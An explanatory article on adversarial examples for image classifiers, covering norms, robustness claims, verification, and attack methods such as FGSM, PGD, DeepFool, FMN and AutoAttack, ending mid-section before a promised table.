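# Testing machine-learning models near their decision boundaries and detecting small deviations

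## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and distance to an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a neural network correctly identifies a panda in a photograph but misidentifies it in an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness.

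Ordinary tests rarely find adversarial examples, because test sets contain naturally occurring inputs and adversarial examples rarely occur by chance. To find out how close a model is to an error, engineers therefore search for changes to an input that cause one (an attack) or try to prove that no such change exists within a stated range (verification). Once the model is in use, they can also watch for signs that an input or the model itself deviates from normal (detection). Much of this work relies on the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model gets wrong.

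### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits, so a negative margin means the network is wrong. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and less for every other class, the margin is 1.5.

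The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. For two classes i and j, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines it as the set of inputs x where f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0, meaning the two logits are equal. A large margin between the logits does not by itself put an input far from the boundary, because multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

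A perturbation is the difference between a changed input and the original, and a norm measures its size. Suppose a perturbation changes three values, by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. Its ℓ0 norm is 3, the number of values changed. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but it is commonly called one.) Its ℓ1 norm is 0.5, the sum of the changes regardless of sign. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.3, the straight-line length, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.2, the largest single change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses three of these norms but acknowledges that none matches human visual perception exactly.

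With a norm in hand, the minimal perturbation is the smallest change that alters the model's answer on a given input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it for the ℓ2 norm as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where k(x) is the class that the model assigns to x. Δ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary.

Testers often fix the distance in advance instead. They set a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation the test allows, and check whether the correct class keeps the largest logit at every point within ε of x. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states robustness at an input in this form and notes that checking it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computing time can grow explosively with network size. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies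 correctly after the attacks tried at a given budget. If a model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly and attacks within the budget then cause errors on 4,500 of those, its robust accuracy is 50%.

The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about which changes are allowed and what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a score changes with each input value, so the attacker can use it to find the most damaging changes. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) notes that even this attacker knows something, for instance that an image classifier takes pixels and was trained on pictures of the classes it names. The paper also advises plotting accuracy as the budget grows, since the model that is more accurate on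 clean inputs may lose accuracy faster under attack.

### How researchers found the phenomenon

The weakness is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive strategy they could devise, and got 0.025% of the malicious files past it.

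Their strategy suited linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; reposted 2017), which they both co-wrote the same year, tested another. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score in small steps to lower the score, and moved the input back within the allowed amount of change whenever it exceeded it. On handwritten digits, this turned a "3" into an image the classifier read as a "7". On PDF files, the attack could only add keywords, since removing content tends to corrupt the file, and 5 to 10 additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. Attackers without access to the model did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

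By Biggio and Roli's account, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a label and expected it to reshape the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named the results "adversarial examples" and reported one for every sample on every network studied. The examples also carried over between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Perturbations made for one network and enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1 caused errors in the other network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

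In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, in the direction given by a single gradient. This changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. A shift of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes cause errors because their effects add up, which can happen even in a linear classifier. Suppose a two-class model computes the score f(x) = w·x + b by multiplying each of 3,072 input values by a weight, adding the products and then adding a constant. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a picture of a cat scores 1.5. The attacker may change each value by at most 8/255 of the range from black to full brightness.

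The worst perturbation lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one (assuming that no value is too close to the end of its range to move). Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.00063. All 3,072 changes together lower it by about 1.93, from 1.5 to −0.43, so the model classifies the cat as a dog. In general, the largest possible shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 61.44. If the weights stay the same size, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single value moves any further.

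If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, about half the changes push towards a wrong answer and half push away from it, so they mostly cancel. The typical net shift is 0.00063 × √3,072, or about 0.035, which is 55 times smaller than the worst case. Flipping the answer would take a shift 43 times the typical size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, the chance of this is below one in 10^400. A tester could run a million noisy copies of the picture, see only correct answers, and have no sign of the error that exists within the same budget.

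For a linear model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the exact size of the minimal perturbation as |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm. Here |f(x)| is 1.5, ‖w‖₂ is about 1.11 and ‖w‖₁ is 61.44, so the nearest error is about 1.35 away in ℓ2 and about 6.2/255 away in ℓ∞. An attacker who prefers to change few values must change at least 75, even if each can move the full range from 0 to 1, and the result would look like speckle.

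Real networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that a similar ratio holds as long as the curvature is small. The boundary is about √d times farther away in a random direction than in the worst direction, where d is the number of input values. They also considered an attacker confined to a random subspace with only 1% of the input's dimensions. The smallest change that reaches the boundary within that subspace is about ten times the minimal perturbation, which is still much smaller than the random noise needed and may be too small to see.

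Szegedy and colleagues measured the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes. One of their small MNIST networks made no errors on its training images under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, yet adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify all of them. Digits under noise of standard deviation 1 were hardly readable to a person but were still classified correctly 51% of the time. A noise test measures how well a model handles random noise, but it tends to miss the worst-case change of the same size, and in high dimensions it almost always does.

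The linear example shows that small changes can add up, but it does not establish why deep networks in particular are fragile. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one, contrary to the assumption behind the linear explanation.

### Closing in on the distance from two sides

Deep networks have no such formula. Testers bracket the distance instead.

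When an attack finds an input that the model gets wrong, the nearest error is at most that far away, but a failed attack gives no bound. In the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors. This was because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, which left a gradient-based attack with little information about which way to move. Evasion became much easier once the attack included a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones. Even a successful attack can find an error much further away than the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues on GoogLeNet, at the smallest setting that fooled it on 90% of images, and the perturbations averaged 4.7% of the image's ℓ2 length. Their own iterative method produced perturbations averaging 0.19%.

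A proof can establish a minimum distance to the nearest error. For a given budget, a verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's logit and an upper bound on each rival's. If the lower bound is above the upper bound for every rival, no change within the budget can alter the answer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses binary search to find the largest budget that passes this check, and the nearest error must be at least that far away. If the check fails, the model may still be safe at that budget, since the computed bounds are usually looser than the true limits.

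In the linear example, the attack at 8/255 succeeds. A proof that no change of up to 5/255 causes an error would also succeed, because such changes shift the score by at most 1.2. Together, these results would place the nearest error between 5/255 and 8/255, and its actual distance is 6.2/255.

On networks small enough for exact computation, researchers have checked how close attacks and proofs come to the true distance to an error. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner and found that its results were often within 6.6% to 13% of the true minimum. Proofs were further off. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the best certified distance in ℓ∞ was less than half the true one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared proofs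 with attacks on ten MNIST digits. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the certified distances were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those the attack found. So most of the uncertainty on small networks came from the proofs. It is harder to know whether attacks come equally close on large networks, because finding the exact distance there takes too much computation.

Attacks and proofs also give upper and lower bounds on a model's accuracy over a whole test set. Certified accuracy, the lower bound, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. If attacks leave 60% of inputs correctly classified and certified accuracy is 40%, the true share of inputs that withstand every such change is between 40% and 60%. The 20% of inputs with neither a successful attack nor a proof are undecided.

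### Three deviations, and how to score a detector

An attacker's altered input is only one possible cause of failure in use. An input may also be unusual without anyone intending harm, such as a photograph taken in fog or a scan from a new machine. It may lie far from anything in the training data, whereas an adversarial example can be very close to a familiar image. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) excludes such natural shifts from its definition of adversarial robustness because they involve no adversary. The model itself may also have changed through a fault or tampering. Biggio and Roli describe backdoors, hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a model with a backdoor may classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carries a certain mark. Measuring distances around clean images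 could miss a backdoor entirely.

For any of the three, a detector computes a score for each case and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold catches more abnormal cases but also flags more normal ones, so a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate. Biggio and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 0.5% before counting how many malicious PDF files evaded detection. At that rate, a mail server that checks a million harmless files a day would raise 5,000 false alarms daily.

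AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still fail at low false-positive rates. Suppose 5% of normal cases score above every abnormal case and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 0.5% the detector detects none of the abnormal cases.

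## Choosing which changes the model must withstand

A robust accuracy of 50% means little until the tester says which changes the attacks could make. For a robustness claim to be testable, the tester has to specify the inputs it covers, the permitted changes, the budget, the attacker's access and what counts as an error. An attack within these limits can then refute the claim. If the claim is only that the model is "robust to small changes", its developer can always reply that a successful change was too large.

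### The parts of a claim

Most research takes its inputs from a test set and lets the attacker alter each one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that real attackers can often choose their own starting point or don't need one. A spammer, for example, can send any message that carries the advertisement. This matters because robust accuracy is an average over inputs. If a model withstands attack on 99% of images, an attacker who can try 500 unrelated images has a better than 99% chance of finding one that fails.

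*Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides standard terms for the attacker's access. It places grey-box access between white-box and black-box access. A grey-box attacker might, for example, know a network's architecture but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers assume it to test the worst case. A claim about black-box attacks also needs to state a limit on the number of queries, since an attacker with a million queries can learn much more than one with a hundred.

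It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues note that research on defences generally assumes that the defender finishes the model first and the attacker then studies it.

An error can mean any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Withstanding untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. A system that estimates distances has no classes, so its claim must state how large a deviation counts as an error, such as more than one metre. In all cases, the permitted changes must not alter the right answer. If they are large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a model that answers "8" is correct.

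### How much each norm permits

A budget in one norm can permit very different changes in another. For a perturbation r of an input with d values,

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖r‖∞.

If each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image moves by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits an ℓ2 change of up to about 6.1. This is 3.5 times as large as the change in the smaller image, although the ℓ∞ budget is half as large.

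An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half its full range. Spread evenly over all values, the same budget changes each one by only 2.3/255 in the smaller image and by about a third of one 8-bit brightness level in the larger image. A proof at that budget would not cover a change of one level to every value in the larger image.

The table gives the size of four changes to a 32 by 32 colour image.

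| Change | Values changed (ℓ0) | Largest change (ℓ∞) | Straight-line length (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| A black square of 5 by 5 pixels turns white | 75 | 1 | 8.66 |
| Black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, move sideways by one pixel | 3,072 | 1 | 55.4 |

The ℓ∞ norm suits changes spread thinly over the whole image. Each value can vary independently within its own range, which makes the limit easy for attacks and verifiers to apply. With a small budget, no part of the picture changes much, but this also excludes a single bright dot. The ℓ2 norm limits the total change and treats all directions alike, which makes it convenient for geometry and for proofs based on Gaussian noise. However, a faint change everywhere and a strong change in one place can have the same ℓ2 norm, as the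 first two rows show.

Sparse changes, measured in ℓ0, suit inputs made of separate items. Examples are dead pixels in a sensor and words added to a spam message. Gilmer and colleagues accept the ℓ0 limit in earlier work on spam because it had a realistic justification there. They reject it for malware because attackers can rewrite a whole program as long as it still does its job.

### Patches and physical objects

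A patch attack replaces one region of an image with any content the attacker likes. The 5 by 5 square in the table covers 2.4% of the image and would exceed any usual ℓ∞ budget. Patches are a better model of stickers and posters, which people see and ignore.

An attacker who alters an object controls the pixels only indirectly, because distance, angle and light also change what the camera records. A claim about physical attacks therefore has to give a range for each. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a test over a range of distances. A ground vehicle with cameras 1.8 m above the ground started 10 m from two printed patches and stopped 2 m away, recording about 144 pairs of images per run.

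Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida studied a physical attack on the same kind of system with two universities in Japan. Stereo systems estimate depth from two cameras mounted side by side. For each point in the left image, the system searches the right image for the best match, and the sideways offset between the two points, called the disparity, gives the distance. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns can confuse the search. If C(x, d) is the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d, a pattern that repeats every s pixels gives

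C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n,

so several disparities fit about equally well. Take cameras 0.3 m apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object 10 m away has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.3 / 10, or 30 pixels. If stripes on it repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 match as well, and these correspond to 15 m and 7.5 m.

The Florida researchers tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models, both in simulation and with a real vehicle at a test site. In one driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Patterns could also make obstacles seem farther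 away, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough to cause an error. All the approaches tested had the same weakness. As defences, the team developed modified AI models and a software change that stops conventional algorithms from choosing a wrong match on repeated patterns.

The September announcement gives no error sizes or failure rates, and the team will present the study in November 2026. Some evidence also suggests that plain repetition does not always work. In *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated patch 7 m away produced a depth estimate of 7.1 m, and the paper concludes that small patches need a more carefully structured pattern. The results may differ because of the pattern, its placement or the depth model.

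Rampazzi stresses that the error can happen without an attacker, since a striped fence can also cause it. A claim limited to deliberate tampering would not cover errors caused by the fence.

### Rotations, weather and wording

A small shift or rotation changes nearly every pixel of a picture but hardly alters what a person sees. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists ordinary rotations and shifts among the attacks that fool image classifiers. The angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts describe these changes much better than a norm does. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way in one-degree steps, combined with whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, give 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of an image. A tester can run them all, though this leaves the angles between the steps unchecked.

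Fog, blur and sensor noise require a different kind of claim, because no attacker chooses them to make the model fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the term non-adversarial, or natural, robustness for a model's behaviour under such shifts. The useful measure is usually the error rate over typical conditions. For example, a claim might require at least 90% accuracy on photographs taken in fog with visibility between 50 and 200 metres. A model can meet that claim even if an attacker could alter every photograph so that the model misclassifies it. However, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that errors under attack and errors under random corruption have a common source, and proposes accuracy in noise as a simple check on defences.

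Text has no equivalent of a pixel change of 8/255. Attackers use paraphrases and small edits, and the number of edits does not measure the change in meaning. Replacing "never" with "always" alters one word but reverses the sentence. A tester can list the permitted substitutions, but if ten words in a review have four acceptable synonyms each, the tester has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, versions to cover. Someone must also decide whether each synonym fits its context. Tekeste and colleagues list certified robustness for language among the field's research gaps.

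### Whether small norms matter for security

Gilmer and colleagues argue that small norm budgets match neither human perception nor real attackers. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or plainly distorted. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images the change is large in every norm. A budget large enough to allow this shift would also allow changes that anyone can see.

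Their argument about attackers holds whichever measure of perception a tester uses. They found more than fifty papers in which the attacker starts from a random test input and must keep the change within a small norm bound. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found none. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. A classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately might even be worse than the one it replaces.

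The usual reply is that researchers need to solve a simple problem before a hard one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), call robustness within a norm budget necessary but not sufficient, and note that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on this well-defined problem, there is little hope for the harder ones in language models, where attackers can send any text and nobody has formally defined a harmful answer. They also report a contrary view, that preventing one behaviour in every context might be simpler than getting every class right.

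The reply justifies using norm budgets to compare methods and measure progress, but not to show that a product is secure. Whether robustness within a norm budget is even necessary depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads image files can set every pixel value, so a model that fails at 8/255 will fail against them, but someone who can only put stickers on signs may be unable to produce such a change. A developer who reports a norm result therefore also needs to state what attackers of the actual product can do.

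### What official texts require

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the inputs at test time and the ability to send queries. In these terms, an ordinary adversarial example is a deployment-stage attack on the integrity of a predictive system by someone who controls its inputs. The taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept.

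The European Union's AI Act is binding but sets no numerical threshold either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial examples, against which providers must take measures "where appropriate". The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but the article does not require them to declare robust accuracy. It specifies no norm or budget, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

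These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to high-risk systems built into products under EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

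ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods, and part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which establish properties by mathematical proof.

### A complete claim

A developer of an image classifier might write the following claim, in which the figure of 5,500 is only an illustration.

> This claim covers version 1.0 of the classifier and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier gives the correct class for at least 5,500 of these images under every permitted change. A permitted change moves each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255 and keeps it between 0 and 1. The attacker knows the weights, the training data and all defences, can compute gradients and send unlimited queries, and chooses the change after the developer has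 fixed the model. The attacker cannot alter the model or its training data. Any answer other than the correct class is an error, including a refusal to answer or a mistake on an unchanged image. The claim does not cover patches, rotations, weather or images from other sources. Finding errors on more than 4,500 images would refute the claim, and establishing it requires a proof for at least 5,500 images that no permitted change causes an error.

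## Finding the smallest damaging change with full access to the model

A budget of 8/255 lets each of an image's 3,072 values move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, which gives about 10^3,780 versions of the image, far too many to try. A tester with access to the weights can follow the gradient instead. Running the network forwards gives its scores, and running it backwards once gives the rate at which any chosen quantity calculated from those scores changes with each input value. Most white-box attacks on image classifiers repeat these two passes many times.

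The attacks solve one of two problems. A fixed-budget attack looks for the change within ε that makes the answer as wrong as possible:

maximise J(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct class and J is a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. A minimum-norm attack looks for the minimal perturbation instead.

In both problems the values of x + r must stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.

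### Attacks within a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every input value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. But a deep network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at first may not lead to an error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM failed to fool the network on some images in certain datasets, even with a very large ε.

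Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(k+1) = P(x_k + η · sign(∇ₓJ(x_k, y))).

Here η is the step size and P is the projection, which returns the input to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes outside the budget. In ℓ∞, the projection clips each value separately. If a pixel value of 100 (out of 255) may move by 8, a step to 109 is clipped to 108. In ℓ2, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. For example, it multiplies a perturbation of length 0.8 by 0.625 to meet a budget of 0.5.

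PGD starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. The search can stall at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an error exists elsewhere within the budget. Testers therefore often rerun PGD from other random points (restarts) and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

PGD can still miss errors. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the loss, which is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is proportional to 1 − p. If the correct class's logit is 1.5 higher than the other, p is 0.82 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all logits by 100 does not change the predicted classes, but it reduces 1 −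 p to about 10^−65. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 1.1 for the next class, the DLR for a picture of a cat is −1.5/3, or −0.5. It is still −0.5 if all the logits are ten times larger. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% accuracy on unchanged images, an attack on the cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.7%. A version of the same attack that used the DLR and aimed at nine wrong classes in turn left 41.2%.

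The step size is also hard to choose, because large steps jump over small regions of error, small steps explore too little, and the best value varies between models. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) sets it automatically, starting at 2ε. In a run of 100 iterations, the attack checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57 and so on, at shortening intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The average gain over the variant that most often did best was less than one percentage point.

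### Attacks that minimise the change

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the exact formula for linear classifiers to a network again and again. For a two-class score f, it treats the network as linear around the current input and estimates the distance to the boundary as

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂.

It then moves the input by this distance straight towards the estimated boundary,

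r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²,

and repeats the calculation from the new position until the answer changes.

Suppose a model has one input value and the score f(x) = x² − 1, and the search starts from x = 3. The score there is 8 and the gradient is 6, so the first estimate of the distance to the boundary is 8/6, or 1.33. The true distance is 2, because the boundary is at x = 1. The next two steps have lengths of 0.53 and 0.13 and bring the total to 1.99. Further steps would approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2%. The first estimate is too small here but would be too large on a score that curves the other way, so |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ on its own is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance.

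With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest, which may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1.5 and "frog" by 3, but the gradient of the gap has length 1 for "dog" and 4 for "frog". The estimated distances are then 1.5 and 0.75, so the boundary with "frog" is nearer. Because the method always takes the nearest boundary, a tester cannot aim it at a chosen class, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. For distances in ℓ∞, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ2 norm.

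On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds and produced slightly larger perturbations. But DeepFool always takes the step that looks best at the moment, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't guarantee that it finds the smallest change.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner combines the size of the change and the error in one objective. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe it as a search for the r that minimises

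‖r‖ + c · max(L(x + r), −κ),

where L is the margin of the correct class. The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the attack should push. Testers who want the smallest change set it to 0, so that the second term stops falling as soon as the input reaches the boundary.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the linear cat-and-dog example, where the margin is 1.5, a change of length t in the worst direction adds t to the first term and reduces the margin by 1.11t. If c is below 0.90, any change increases the total, so the best r is zero. If c is above 0.90, the minimum is at the boundary, 1.35 away. In a deep network the right value of c differs from image to image, and too large a value makes the error term outweigh the size term, so the search may settle on a needlessly large change. The attack therefore runs many times per image, using binary search to choose c.

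Pintor and colleagues' own method, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), avoids this repetition by adjusting a budget during a single run. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Update ε. If the attack has not yet found an error, it sets ε to the current size of the perturbation plus the estimated remaining distance, L/‖∇L‖, much as DeepFool would. Once it has found one, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ whenever the current input is misclassified and by 1 + γ whenever it is not.
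2. Update the perturbation. The attack takes a step that lowers the margin, projects the result back to within ε, and clips all values to between 0 and 1.

The factor γ shrinks during the run, so the budget ε moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. Suppose the boundary is 1.35 away and the attack has found an error at 1.40. Cutting ε by 5% gives 1.33, where no error exists. Raising it by 4% gives 1.38, where the attack succeeds again, and cutting it by 3% gives 1.34. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it has found. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning FMN's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit on ε so that the first steps can explore freely.

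Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other minimum-norm attacks on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with 1,000 test images each. FMN often came close to its final result with only half or a fifth as many queries as the other attacks needed. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the median ℓ2 perturbation was 1.23 for FMN and 4.22 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, even after tuning for each image. A tester who ran only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have overestimated the network's robustness more than threefold. On another MNIST network trained to resist attacks, FMN did worse than an older ℓ2 attack called DDN, with a median of 0.94 compared with 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions around the clean images slowed FMN's first steps.

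### When to use each kind

A fixed-budget attack suits a claim about a specific budget, such as that a model still classifies 5,500 images correctly under changes of up to 8/255. It also pushes the input as far into the wrong class as the budget allows, whereas a minimum-norm attack stops at the boundary, where a slight disturbance can undo the error. Croce and Hein therefore left a boundary-seeking attack out of their tests of randomised models, which can return different answers for the same input.

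A minimum-norm attack is the better choice when no budget has been set or when the tester wants to compare models at several budgets. It returns one distance per image, which the tester can use to calculate robust accuracy at any budget ε without attacking again. It can also be just as strong as a fixed-budget attack. On an ImageNet network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN, a minimum-norm attack, fooled the model on 65.8% of images, while PGD, which works to a fixed budget, fooled it on 61.7%. Testers can also convert a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by running it at different budgets and searching for the smallest that works, but this takes more queries.

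### AutoAttack and the case for ensembles

Many attacks are variations on the same technique, as Pintor and colleagues point out, so they tend to fail together. Croce and Hein combined four that differ in their loss, their aim or their use of gradients, and named the combination AutoAttack:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, with a run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
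- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-norm attack that estimates the distance to the boundary as DeepFool does and tries to stay near the boundary while reducing the change. It also targets nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The settings are the same for every model. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks.

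Targeting specific classes can help even when any misclassification counts, because the search moves in a different direction for each target. On one CIFAR-10 model, untargeted APGD with five restarts reduced robust accuracy to 48.4%, while nine targeted runs reduced it to 35.9%. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

The results of the single attacks show why researchers moved to ensembles. Each one failed badly on at least one model where another succeeded. Three of the CIFAR-10 models in the study illustrate this (all figures are percentages):

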